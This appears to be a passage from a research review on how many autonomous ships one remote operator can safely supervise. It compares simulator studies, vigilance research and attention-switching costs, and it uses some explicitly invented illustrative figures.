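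The two methods also gave conflicting results for individuals. The man whose workload score rose the most had only low correlations between his EEG and the change of scenario, while the man whose score rose the least had some of the high correlations.

### Why measures disagree, and which to combine

Disagreement of this kind is common. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task, and measured workload with a self-rating and a secondary task. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent overall as workload rose, but half the participants showed this link on only one of the two workload measures, and another 30 per cent showed it on neither.

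One reason is that people can work harder to keep their performance steady. An operator who goes from three ships to four may report more effort but respond just as quickly, until they can't work any harder. Another reason is that people can't report what they have missed. An operator who never notices an unlit boat near ship E may rate their workload low and their awareness high, and have a calm heartbeat. A SAGAT question about ship E could reveal the gap in awareness, and the CPA might reveal it later.

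A study of several ships should therefore give priority to the time to the first useful action and the resulting CPA, measured for each event and each ship. Eye tracking can also show how long it had been since the operator last looked at the ship in trouble, which helps explain a slow response. Researchers should use SAGAT in separate runs, because a freeze gives the operator a break and a hint, which would distort the reaction times. They should score the SAGAT answers separately for each ship, since an average of 80 per cent across five ships could mean that the operator answered every question correctly about four ships and none about the fifth.

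To measure workload, participants could rate each event while watching a replay and complete the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each run. Heart and EEG recordings are optional, but they require long runs and careful removal of muscle signals. The experiment has to vary the number of ships while keeping the weather, visibility and difficulty of each ship's route the same, and different participants have to start with different numbers of ships. Each added ship would still bring its own traffic and radio calls, because handling these is part of supervising it.

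## What happens in simulators when one operator is given more ships?

Operators supervising three ships rate their workload higher than operators supervising one, and in an experiment with 32 people, those supervising three also performed worse. Much less evidence exists for larger numbers of ships. In one experiment comparing three ships with six, the two groups rated their workload almost the same, but one group had only four people and the other five.

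MUNIN's researchers gave every operator a desk for six ships and varied the emergencies, while later researchers varied the number of ships.

### Six ships and one emergency

*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day MUNIN trial with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The participants were 28 to 49 years old and averaged ten years at sea. Each prepared for about two hours, including roughly an hour of instruction and practice at the workstation, which had a dashboard for each of six ships. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, the engineer advised on machinery, and a member of the project team played the supervisor.

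The five scenarios were two engine faults, a storm that the automatic weather routing could not handle, a vessel that failed to give way, and an approach to port with a crew coming aboard. Each scenario had one operator, so the trial's evidence on how operators respond to a particular emergency comes from one person.

Operators had trouble following the emergencies even though each one affected only one ship. One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks because their attention had narrowed to part of the workstation. In the scenario with the vessel that failed to give way, the operator expected to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain then had to learn about the situation from the operator's account and the shared screens, which took more time. Some alarms also came late because the project had set their thresholds badly, and one participant said that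 "the system creates panic".

MacKinnon and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from MUNIN's trials, although two of the three also worked on *From desk to field*. They remained confident that the displays let one person monitor six ships safely. Their final report does not mention the missed alarm or the late call, or define how slow or overloaded an operator would have to be for the hypothesis to fail. According to both accounts, unfinished software may have affected the results, so the trial is weak evidence both for and against one person monitoring six ships.

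MacKinnon and colleagues also found no reason to reject the idea that an operator could catch up and take direct control when another vessel was, for example, four nautical miles away. If the two ships were approaching head-on at 15 knots each, the operator would have eight minutes before they met. Veitch and colleagues later used a much harder test, with windows of 20 and 60 seconds.

MUNIN's extra session, at Chalmers University in May 2015, was harder. Its six scenarios combined alerts on one or two ships with yellow flags, red flags or both, and operators also dealt with distractions such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues report only general impressions from all the scenarios together, so their results don't show how much harder it is to handle alerts on two ships than on one. Of the ten aspects of the situation that participants rated, concentration scored highest. In interviews,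 participants said they ranked their tasks to keep the situation manageable. The researchers thought that participants generally performed well but that more complex events might still overload one person. They do not report how many people took part, how quickly they responded or how many alerts they missed.

### One, three or six ships

For Arholm's 2019 master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 men supervised simulated cargo ships at MARIN. Four had one ship, four had three and five had six. The men were between 21 and 72 years old and included maritime students, current and former mariners, and vessel traffic staff. Each had a 30-minute briefing and 20 minutes to practise.

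Every participant then did four half-hour sessions. The first had no planned incident, so that participants would come to trust the automation. The other three came in random order. One involved a head-on meeting with a crewed vessel, one a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and one a rudder failure.

The workstation had a chart, a radar, a display of the selected ship's speed and heading, a control window and a small status display. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them. A red light on the status display showed when the rudder failed, but participants had to detect all other problems themselves. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the experiment mostly tested takeovers.

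The table shows the average results for each group. Lower is better for both ratings.

| Measure | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Awareness rating | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Reaction time, seconds | 37 | 25 | 52 |
| CPA in the head-on meeting, nautical miles | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| CPA with the sudden vessel, nautical miles | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
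| CPA after the rudder failure, nautical miles | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

The workload rating uses the six NASA-TLX scales, and the awareness rating uses questions based on SART, excluding those about workload. Both ratings were worse with three ships than with one, but barely changed beyond three. The only significant differences were between one ship and six, with p-values of 0.038 for workload and 0.048 for awareness. The gap between one ship and three was nearly as large, but it was not significant with four people in each group.

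Arholm's experiment was too small to tell whether workload levelled off after three ships or kept rising steeply. The averages and standard deviations in the thesis give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.71 for the change in rated workload from three ships to six. The upper end is almost as large as the 0.78 increase from one ship to three.

Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) also found higher workload with three ships than with one. Their paper, *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, describes two simulation exercises with gamers as the novices and navigators as the experts. The three men in the EEG study by Kari and colleagues rated their workload higher with five ships than with three, but the five-ship scenario also had worse weather and more traffic.

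Participants know how many ships they have, so anyone who supervises one ship and then three may expect the second task to feel harder. Arholm's participants each worked with only one number of ships. Their ratings are therefore less open to this expectation, but differences between the people in each group affect the comparison more.

### Reaction times and passing distances

Arholm found no significant difference in reaction time between the groups. The three-ship group was the fastest on average, probably because of the people in it rather than the number of ships. Arholm took reaction times from eye-tracking recordings, and the loss of one recording left four people in each group.

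The results varied so much within each group that the experiment could have missed a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from operators being about 31 seconds faster with six ships than with one to 60 seconds slower. A delay of 60 seconds would use up even the longer of the two time windows that Veitch and colleagues set.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed to detect a difference reliably:

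n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation, d is the size of the difference, and n is the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real. Reaction times in Arholm's study had a standard deviation of about 28 seconds within groups, and the gap between one ship and six was about 15 seconds. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 56 people in each group.

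Reaction time also depended on the type of incident. It averaged 16 seconds for the head-on meeting, which participants could see developing from the start, compared with 65 seconds for the vessel that appeared suddenly and 55 seconds for the rudder failure. Most participants with a failed rudder noticed the red light late because it was low on the left-hand monitor, outside their normal line of sight.

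The closest point of approach (CPA) did not differ significantly between the groups either. The vessel that appeared suddenly came dangerously close in all three groups, at about 200 metres on average with one ship, 55 metres with three and 40 metres with six. Most participants had a collision or grounding in that session, which was also the only one in which a faster reaction led to a larger CPA.

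Another weakness of CPA in this experiment is that Arholm measured it only to the vessel that caused the incident, so it leaves out much of the harm that extra ships could cause. If one of a participant's six ships passed that vessel at a safe distance while another ran aground, the grounding would not affect the CPA.

The awareness ratings do not fill this gap. Participants who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but their closest point of approach (CPA) was not significantly larger.

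In the abstract, Arholm states that the system "fails to support SA [situation awareness] for more than 1 vessel", because participants with three or six ships reported lower awareness and higher workload than those with one. But the three-ship group did not differ significantly from the one-ship group, and the ratings did not predict performance well. In the discussion, Arholm is more cautious, considering that one person might manage several ships with a better interface and noting that participants with only one ship showed signs of boredom.

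The groundings would be better evidence for the abstract's claim. Arholm reports many collisions and groundings among ships that participants had left unsupervised, but the results chapter does not give the number for each group.

### The experiment with 32 people

Veitch and colleagues provide the best evidence that extra ships affect performance. They varied five factors, each with two options:

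- the participant was a gamer or a navigator
- the participant monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes
- there were one or three vessels
- the critical time window was 20 or 60 seconds
- a decision support system was available or not.

Five factors with two options each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, which suggests that each participant had a different combination. If so, 16 people supervised one vessel and 16 supervised three, and the two groups had the same mix of the other four factors, such as gamers or navigators and long or short monitoring. Any difference between the groups would then most likely be due to the number of vessels.

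In *Dataset for: Human factor influences on supervisory control* (Veitch, 2023), participants supervised autonomous ferries, and each dealt with a handover and then a takeover. They performed worse with three vessels than with one. They also performed worse with a shorter time window and without decision support, while the length of monitoring had only minor effects.

Some drop in performance is to be expected when an operator goes from one ship to three, and it does not by itself show that three are too many. A company or regulator needs to know whether operators still do well enough, which requires a standard, such as the share of emergencies an operator must resolve within the critical time window. A drop from 99 per cent with one ship to 98 per cent with three may be acceptable, but a drop to 70 per cent is not.

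A company would also want to know whether decision support makes up for the extra ships. It could compare people who had three vessels and decision support with people who had one vessel and no support. If the design was balanced, each group would have eight people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Veitch has published the raw data on performance and reaction time, so other researchers can make such comparisons.

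Every participant did the handover before the takeover, so they may have been more practised, or more suspicious, by the second event. This makes handovers and takeovers harder to compare. It is less of a problem for comparing participants who had one ship with those who had three, because both groups did the events in the same order.

### How operators lost track of ships

Arholm's notes on what participants did help explain why ships ran aground, which the averages do not. The notes describe several ways of losing track of a ship.

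The most common problem was that participants concentrated on one ship for too long. Every participant with more than one ship did this at some point, leaving their other ships unsupervised. One participant with six ships suggested a reminder for any ship the operator had not checked for a certain time.

Høstmark and colleagues recorded something similar when one of the three ships in their simulation was on a collision course with a leisure boat. Of the six participants with usable recordings, five mostly looked at the area around the two vessels and one looked around more widely. Most participants also tried to call the boat by radio. Focusing on a ship in danger is reasonable, but something could happen to another ship in the meantime.

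The scenario used by Høstmark and colleagues included almost exactly that test. About a minute after the leisure boat turned away, a different ship failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. They do not report how many participants anticipated the collision. Participants were watching a recording, so they could only say what they would have done. But the time at which each participant first mentioned the approaching dock would have shown how quickly they returned their attention to the other ships.

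Three of Arholm's participants also forgot which ships they had taken off automatic navigation, and two of their ships ran aground. Arholm describes two groundings, possibly the same ones, in which a participant with six ships slowed one manually, went to check the others and came back to find it aground. Both happened in the session with no planned incident, so the participants had caused the emergencies themselves.

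The interface made this mistake more likely. Participants could not change a ship's speed while it followed its route automatically, so to slow down they had to take over the steering as well. Six participants asked for a way to change only the speed, which would be tactical control. Having to steer is a nuisance with one ship, which the operator is likely to be watching, but it is riskier with six because the other five also need attention.

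Some participants took control of the wrong ship, which Arholm calls "ship confusion", and this caused at least one grounding. Selecting a ship on the status display switched some of the other screens to that ship, but participants had to change the control window separately. Seven participants, nearly all of whom had more than one ship, complained about this. An experiment with one ship would not reveal the mistake, because it is only possible with more than one.

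Participants also intervened when they did not need to. Arholm had told them that the ships would keep one nautical mile from other vessels, but the displays did not show whether a ship had detected a vessel or what it planned to do. In the head-on meeting, only two participants waited long enough for the automation to act, and the rest took manual control. An unnecessary intervention takes the operator's time away from the other ships and adds another ship in manual control to remember.

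Checking a closest point of approach (CPA) took eight clicks. One participant avoided this by covering the chart with CPA windows, but had only one ship. An operator with six ships would have needed far more windows, which would have hidden more of the chart.

Better displays could prevent many of these errors, for example by switching every screen to the same ship with one click. But operators would still have to choose which ship to look at, which was the problem every participant with several ships had.

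### Gamers and navigators

The 2024 paper on the experiment by Veitch and colleagues reports that video gamers and the other participants both had useful skills and that neither group did better. The abstract of a 2023 preprint had reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and with decision support, in the gamers' favour. That gave some support to the idea that gamers might be good at supervising several ships if the work mainly means dividing attention between screens.

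The number of vessels affected performance in both versions. This result is more reliable than a finding that gamers cope better with extra vessels, because the comparison can include all 32 people, 16 on each side. Dividing a balanced sample by both skill and number of vessels leaves eight people in each group, and dividing it by decision support too leaves four. With groups this small, a few unusually good or bad performances can change the result.

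Kaarstad and colleagues found that some interaction designs were particularly difficult for novices. Display design also affected how well navigators understood the situation. A company that hires operators without experience at sea would therefore need to test its own displays on those operators rather than rely on results from navigators.

Arholm had only two or three people from each occupation, too few to compare the occupations. MUNIN's trial had only experienced seafarers, and one of its late calls for help came from a mariner who was confident of handling the problem alone. Experience at sea helps an operator understand what a ship is doing, but these experiments do not show that it helps an operator keep track of several ships.

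### Sample size, session length, interface and realism

MARIN has since run a more elaborate simulation, in which 12 naval professionals operated a frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days. It linked a bridge simulator, a remote station for the uncrewed vessels and several other simulators. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, both with four uncrewed vessels, so it is more informative about teamwork than about the effect of adding vessels.

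The table summarises the experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Ships | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIN, Man and colleagues | 4 master mariners and 1 engineer | Desk for 6, emergency on 1 | Five scenarios over two days | A missed alarm and a late call for help |
| MUNIN, MacKinnon and colleagues | Number not reported | Desk for 6, alerts on 1 or 2 | Six scenarios over three days | Inconclusive |
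| Arholm | 13 students, mariners and vessel traffic staff | 1, 3 or 6 | Four sessions of 30 minutes | Ratings worse with 6 than with 1; no significant difference in reaction time or CPA |
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | 1 or 3 | 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring, then emergencies | Worse performance with 3 |
| Kaarstad and colleagues | Gamers and navigators | 1 or 3 | Two simulation exercises | Higher workload with 3 |
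| Høstmark and colleagues | 8 navigators and vessel traffic operators | 3 | One recorded crossing of 12 minutes | Most participants focused on the ship in danger |
| MARIN | 12 naval professionals | 4, alongside a frigate | Two ways of organising the work | No comparison of ship numbers |

The finding that three ships are harder to supervise than one is fairly secure. It appears in both ratings and performance, and it is unsurprising. However, the experiments by Veitch, Kaarstad, Høstmark and their colleagues all came from one Norwegian research project, Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

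For larger numbers of ships, the main problem is sample size. Only Arholm's experiment in the table compares three ships with a higher number, and it had nine people in those two groups. None compares three ships with four, which is the next step for a company in Massterly's position.

The sessions were also short. Arholm's participants monitored for half an hour at a time and had three planned incidents in two hours. Participants in such experiments expect something to go wrong, while a real operator may go many watches without an emergency. Four of Arholm's participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. Short sessions probably make operators look more alert than they would be midway through an ordinary eight-hour watch.

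The interfaces probably had the opposite effect, since several were prototypes with obvious faults and participants had little time to learn them. MUNIN's researchers rejected their hypothesis about precise remote manoeuvring mainly because operators were not familiar enough with the ship's handling and the tool's limited functions. But a poor interface cannot fully explain Arholm's results. Participants gave the system an average usability score of 68.65 out of 100, slightly above the industry average of 68, so people can steer the wrong ship even with an interface they find reasonably easy to use.

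Most of Arholm's participants thought the traffic was too light, which would make six ships easier to supervise than in a busy sea. Most also continued to distrust the automation, and some tried to control nearly all their ships themselves. This made the work harder than supervision should be, but it may also have kept them more alert than operators who had learned to trust the system.

These biases do not cancel out in a way that would let us correct the results. The experiments justify testing each increase above one ship separately, with the company's own displays and a full-length watch. They do not justify assigning six ships to one operator, but they also don't rule out that a well-equipped operator could supervise that many.

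## What does long, uneventful monitoring do to an operator?

Arholm's participants watched their ships for half an hour at a time, while a real watch can last eight hours. Psychologists have studied long watches since the 1940s. In the laboratory, people usually start missing rare events within about half an hour, a decline in detection called the vigilance decrement. Most of the evidence comes from people watching clocks, lights and radar screens, so how well it applies to ships depends on how similar the work is.

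### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He simulated their job in the laboratory with the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank face one step a second, and participants had to report its occasional double steps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, at least 99% of movements were single steps.

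Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Without a break, people missed far more double steps after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low. Those who had a break did as well in their second half-hour as in their first.

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, place the steepest fall in vigilance within the first half-hour. Averages over half-hour blocks can't test this. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that researchers often averaged over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve that changes fastest. On some demanding tasks the decline starts within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

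The size of the fall in detection varies too. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it started at about 67 and 72 per cent and ended a little above 50. Teichner compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, the loss was small and had essentially stopped growing after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. But Teichner thought the data were weak, because participants had little practice and few studies established how well they could detect the signal before the watch began.

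### Exhausted or wandering attention

One explanation is that the observer has to keep making a difficult judgement with little to go on, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. If so, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline, and several experiments have found that they do. Lack of sleep also makes the decline worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

The rival explanation is that watching is dull, so attention drifts to other thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite evidence for this. People have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and they report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on.

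A third account, resource-control theory, attempts to reconcile the two. It holds that mental resources stay constant but the ability to keep them on the task weakens, so more of them go to mind-wandering over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together, as the theory predicts, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the link between the two declines as relatively small.

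Which account is right matters to a company deciding how many ships to give an operator. Extra ships could help if the operator's mind is wandering, but would make things worse if the operator is already exhausted. A break helps under any of the accounts.

It also matters what kind of error people make. An operator may lose the ability to tell a real problem from a harmless event, or may simply become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these using the hit rate (the share of real problems reported) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events reported as problems):

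d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a higher c means greater caution. The figures below are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
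| Later, less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Both of the later operators miss 31 per cent of problems. A manager could help the cautious one by making clear that nobody minds an unnecessary call to the captain. That would not help the other, who needs a rest or a clearer display.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that Broadbent and Gregory found people became more cautious about reporting signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found they became less sensitive to them. Some early investigators suggested that caution is the main change when events come slowly, and that sensitivity falls more when they come fast. On that view, an operator on a quiet ocean watch would mainly become more cautious about reporting signals.

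People may also have stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real problems nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mix of greater caution and lower sensitivity. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite point more consistently to caution and lapses of attention than to lower sensitivity.

### From the laboratory to a real watch

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make participants keep a pointless watch. Some evidence supports this. In a study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, sensitivity did not fall with time.

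However, Hemmerich and colleagues also point to declines in vigilance during surveillance and military monitoring, and among drivers supervising automated cars. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* adds reports from other workplaces, including air traffic control, nuclear power plants and baggage screening. The decrement therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but it is not inevitable. It is also an average, and a smooth curve that describes a group often fits its individual members badly, so a company could not use one to set the minute at which each operator needs relief.

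Watching ships is in some ways easier than watching Mackworth's clock. The clock's double step is over in a second, while a ship that has left its route stays visibly off it, and the error grows. An operator whose mind wanders for half a minute can still catch a slow problem, though perhaps not one with a critical time window of 20 seconds. Operators can also talk, move around and choose what to look at.

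On the other hand, real emergencies are far rarer than the double steps in Mackworth's clock test, and watches last longer than most experiments. Veitch and colleagues compared 5 and 30 minutes of monitoring and found only minor effects, but 30 minutes is about when Mackworth's participants began to do badly.

### Underload and reliable automation

Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. In mind-wandering, by contrast, the capacity is still there but the person is using it for something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator on a busy watch has 100 units of capacity and uses 60. On a quiet watch, the work needs only 10 units, and capacity shrinks to 40. If a problem then raises demand to 60 units, the operator is overloaded, even though the same demand was manageable on the busy watch. Arholm reports that Young and Stanton thought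 underload might be a bigger concern than overload because it is harder to detect.

During a quiet watch, operators also see that the automation works, and they may become complacent, relying on it so much that they stop checking it properly. In experiments by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, people detected fewer automation failures the more reliable the automation was, and a later team found the same with more levels of reliability. Experience may not protect against this. In a study by Riley, airline pilots showed the tendency more strongly than students, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick warned participants in a simulated flight task not to trust a decision aid completely. The participants still relied on it too much when it failed, and they performed worse overall than people who had no aid.

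Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues found a similar problem in a maritime experiment with 12 people in 2018. The automation failed without triggering an alarm, and only one of the participants without specific training noticed. The researchers blamed over-reliance and ineffective monitoring. The sample is tiny, but a human supervisor is most needed when the automation fails without reporting it, and on a real ship that supervisor may have seen the automation work correctly for months.

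More reliable automation can make a fleet safer even if operators become worse at catching its failures. Suppose a fleet's automation fails without raising an alarm 100 times a year and operators catch 80 per cent of the failures, leaving 20 unnoticed. An improved version fails 10 times a year, but the operators trust it more and catch only half, leaving five unnoticed. The fleet is safer, but the company can no longer assume that its operators catch 80 per cent of failures.

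### The out-of-the-loop experiment

Complacent operators don't look closely enough. Endsley and Kiris showed in 1995 that people can also lose track of a situation because they are watching decisions instead of making them. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and then made it fail. Participants who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The amount of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

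Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. To plot a route around a shoal, an operator has to work out where the shoal is, how much room the ship needs and where else it could go. An operator watching the automation plot it can follow every move without working out any of that.

A company can choose how much of the thinking to leave with the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and each can be assigned to the person, the computer or both. A ship's automation could offer two routes around some fishing boats and let the operator pick. With one ship, this would probably keep the operator better informed with little extra work. With six ships, the choices might come too often for the operator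 to think about each one, and approving whatever the computer lists first would be as passive as watching.

### Day and evening watches in a simulated centre

Li, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, tested remote ship operators for longer than the experiments in the previous section did. Six male postgraduates in navigation, with an average age of about 25, each controlled a simulated container ship in two four-hour sessions on different days, one starting at 08:00 and the other at 19:00. The ship left the port of Yantian in China, followed the coast for two hours and returned. An event, such as an encounter with another ship or a change in the weather, occurred about every half-hour.

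After every 25 minutes, the participant went to a separate room for five minutes to rate his workload and sleepiness and take reaction-time tests.

| Average | Day | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | 2.88 | 4.72 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 35.90 | 43.85 |
| Reaction time to a sound, milliseconds | 475 | 536 |
| Reaction time when choosing a response, milliseconds | 489 | 533 |

All four differences were significant, but simple reactions to a visual signal did not differ. Sleepiness rose during both sessions, levelling off after about an hour and a half in the daytime session and two hours in the evening one. Workload showed no clear trend over time, so a manager who tracked only workload would have missed the growing sleepiness.

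Reacting 61 milliseconds more slowly hardly matters in itself within a 20-second window. Sleepiness matters more because a sleepy operator may not notice the problem at all, though these tests did not measure that. The evening session also ended at 23:00, so its results are weak evidence about a watch at 04:00, when most people would be even sleepier.

The design probably also hid any vigilance decrement. Participants steered one ship through a varied trip rather than supervising several ships on uneventful trips, and they left the desk every 25 minutes. Mackworth's results suggest that such breaks could be enough to keep detection from declining. Sleepiness still rose, however, so a centre should not assume that short breaks will keep its operators awake.

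### Would more ships relieve the boredom?

Some of Arholm's participants seemed bored when supervising one ship, which suggests giving operators more ships. The argument is based on an inverted U, in which people perform best at a moderate level of demand and worse when demand is lower or higher. If one quiet ship demands too little of the operator, adding a few more should improve performance.

Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined over time under low and high mental load but held steady at a level in between. Later work did not always reproduce this result. Other studies have found that people do better when a monitoring task is more engaging or more varied. Teichner also noted that performance tends to decline less with complicated displays than with simple ones. He named one possible exception, which is much closer to supervising several ships: when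 someone must monitor two sources at once and respond to both.

Even if the curve is right, a company cannot tell from it how many ships correspond to its peak, and the best number in mid-ocean could be too many an hour later.

Extra monitoring also doesn't give an operator more active work, and it didn't improve performance in two versions of the Clock Test. In one, participants had a second display showing an aircraft and were warned to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone, which made no difference to their performance. In the other, they had to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock, and they did worse overall.

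Emergencies would still be rare for an operator supervising several ships. Suppose each ship needs help once in 30 days and three operators split each day into eight-hour watches. An operator with one ship would get a request about once in 90 watches. An operator with six ships would get one about every 15 watches, or about three weeks of work. Getting one request per watch would take 90 ships.

Extra ships add routine checks. At one check per ship per hour, six ships mean 48 checks in a watch and 720 between requests for help. Making 720 checks and finding nothing wrong is itself a vigilance task. People become less inclined to report what they see when targets are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2 and 36 per cent and found that people reported a smaller proportion of the targets when they were rarer.

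A second or third ship might well help an operator who is monitoring one ship on an empty sea, especially if the ships are on different kinds of voyage. But boredom is a poor reason to assign six ships, because the operator would still be responsible for all six when two of them needed help, and a company can make a watch less dull without adding ships.

### Breaks, checks and other remedies

Breaks are the best-supported remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched for double steps and also pressed a button when a light flashed. Detection dropped and reactions slowed, but both changes were much smaller when people had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

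Shortening the watch helps less unless it becomes very short. Li and colleagues' participants reached their peak sleepiness within two hours, so cutting an eight-hour watch to four would still leave a long sleepy stretch. Rotating operators every half-hour would follow Mackworth more closely, but it takes twice as many people. If two operators alternate on six ships, the centre employs one person for every three ships on that watch, unless each does other useful work between turns. The staffing plan by Kretschmann and colleagues had three relief operators for 15 desks. If they did nothing else, they could give each operator a 12-minute break every hour, but none would be free for an emergency. Each change of operator also puts someone in charge who has not been following the ships.

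MUNIN suggested avoiding night work by having centres around the world pass ships to one another, so that each worked only in daylight. This would deal with the sleepiness of night watches but not with boredom, and a small company with a few coastal ships could hardly afford it.

Scheduled checks give the operator something to do, and the psychologist Brian Shackel showed how this can work. He took the clock test on several nights without sleep in 1952, and his score never dropped. He later explained that he had paced the room counting the clicks, looked at the pointer after about 25, and pressed the button if it was a step too far ahead. The test allowed 15 seconds for a response, so he was usually in time. One person's result is weak evidence, but his method replaced constant watching with a calculation and a comparison. An operator could do something similar by writing down where each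 ship should be at the next check and how close it should pass to the nearest vessel. Ticking a box marked "checked" would not have the same effect, because an operator can do that without looking.

Feedback also reduces the decrement, but operators rarely get any because so little goes wrong. A centre could insert simulated faults into the displays and tell operators afterwards which ones they had caught. It would have to ensure that nobody sent a real ship a command in response to a simulated fault, or dismissed a real fault as a test. Appeals to try harder are less dependable. Mackworth's participants improved sharply after an encouraging telephone message, but the call was also an interruption. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Rewards helped only briefly in another experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite.

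The drop among participants waiting for a telephone call suggests that added tasks are the riskiest remedy. The safest tasks require the operator to look at the ships, such as updating an arrival time or comparing fuel use with the plan. Operators should be able to drop these tasks at once and choose when to do them, since people monitor better when they control the pace.

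## What does it cost to switch attention from one ship to another?

An operator who leaves one ship to help another has to work out what is happening around the second ship while the first keeps moving, and then has to catch up on the first. This sets the operator back more than interrupting a fuel calculation to answer an alarm, which does little harm because the calculation will be the same afterwards.

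In the laboratory, people need only a few seconds to resume an interrupted task. An operator probably needs tens of seconds or more to understand the traffic around a ship again, and this delay usually determines whether they can help a second ship in time.

### One switch, step by step

Suppose an operator is guiding ship A past an anchored tanker when ship B signals that it needs help with crossing traffic. Ship B's critical time window closes in 60 seconds, so the operator must send it a useful command before then. The times below are assumptions chosen to show how the operator uses that minute.

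| Step | Assumed time | Clock at the end | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and see which ship it concerns | 4 s | 0:04 | The operator is absorbed in ship A and misses it |
| Leave ship A in a safe state | 8 s | 0:12 | Ship A stays in manual control with nobody steering |
| Bring up ship B on every screen | 5 s | 0:17 | The control window still belongs to ship A |
| Rebuild ship B's traffic picture | 25 s | 0:42 | The operator overlooks a vessel or mixes up the two ships |
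| Decide what to do | 8 s | 0:50 | The chosen turn creates a new conflict |
| Send the command | 4 s | 0:54 | The command goes to the wrong ship |
| Check that ship B responds | 10 s | 1:04 | The operator skips the check |
| Return to ship A and take the first useful action | 16 s | 1:20 | The operator has forgotten the plan for ship A |

The operator sends the command with six seconds to spare. If it took the operator seven seconds longer to regain an understanding of the situation, the command would be too late. If the window were only 20 seconds, it would close three seconds after the operator started looking at ship B's traffic.

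An operator who had been watching only ship B could skip the second and third steps and might need five seconds instead of 25 to update their picture of the situation. They would then send the same command after 21 seconds. On these assumptions, switching from another ship adds 33 seconds, over half of the window.

Meanwhile, ship A goes 68 seconds without useful attention and travels about 350 metres at 10 knots. The eight seconds allowed for leaving it are optimistic if the operator is in the middle of a turn. If making ship A safe took 20 seconds instead, ship B's command would go out at 1:06.

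### Picking up the thread

Psychologists have measured part of the last step as the resumption lag, the delay between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful action on it. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured it in 96 students playing a computer game in which they sent tanks with limited fuel and ammunition against targets. Thirty times in an hour, a simulated radar screen replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds, and the students had to classify contacts as friendly or hostile. When the game returned, they took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 1.9 seconds between actions when they weren't interrupted.

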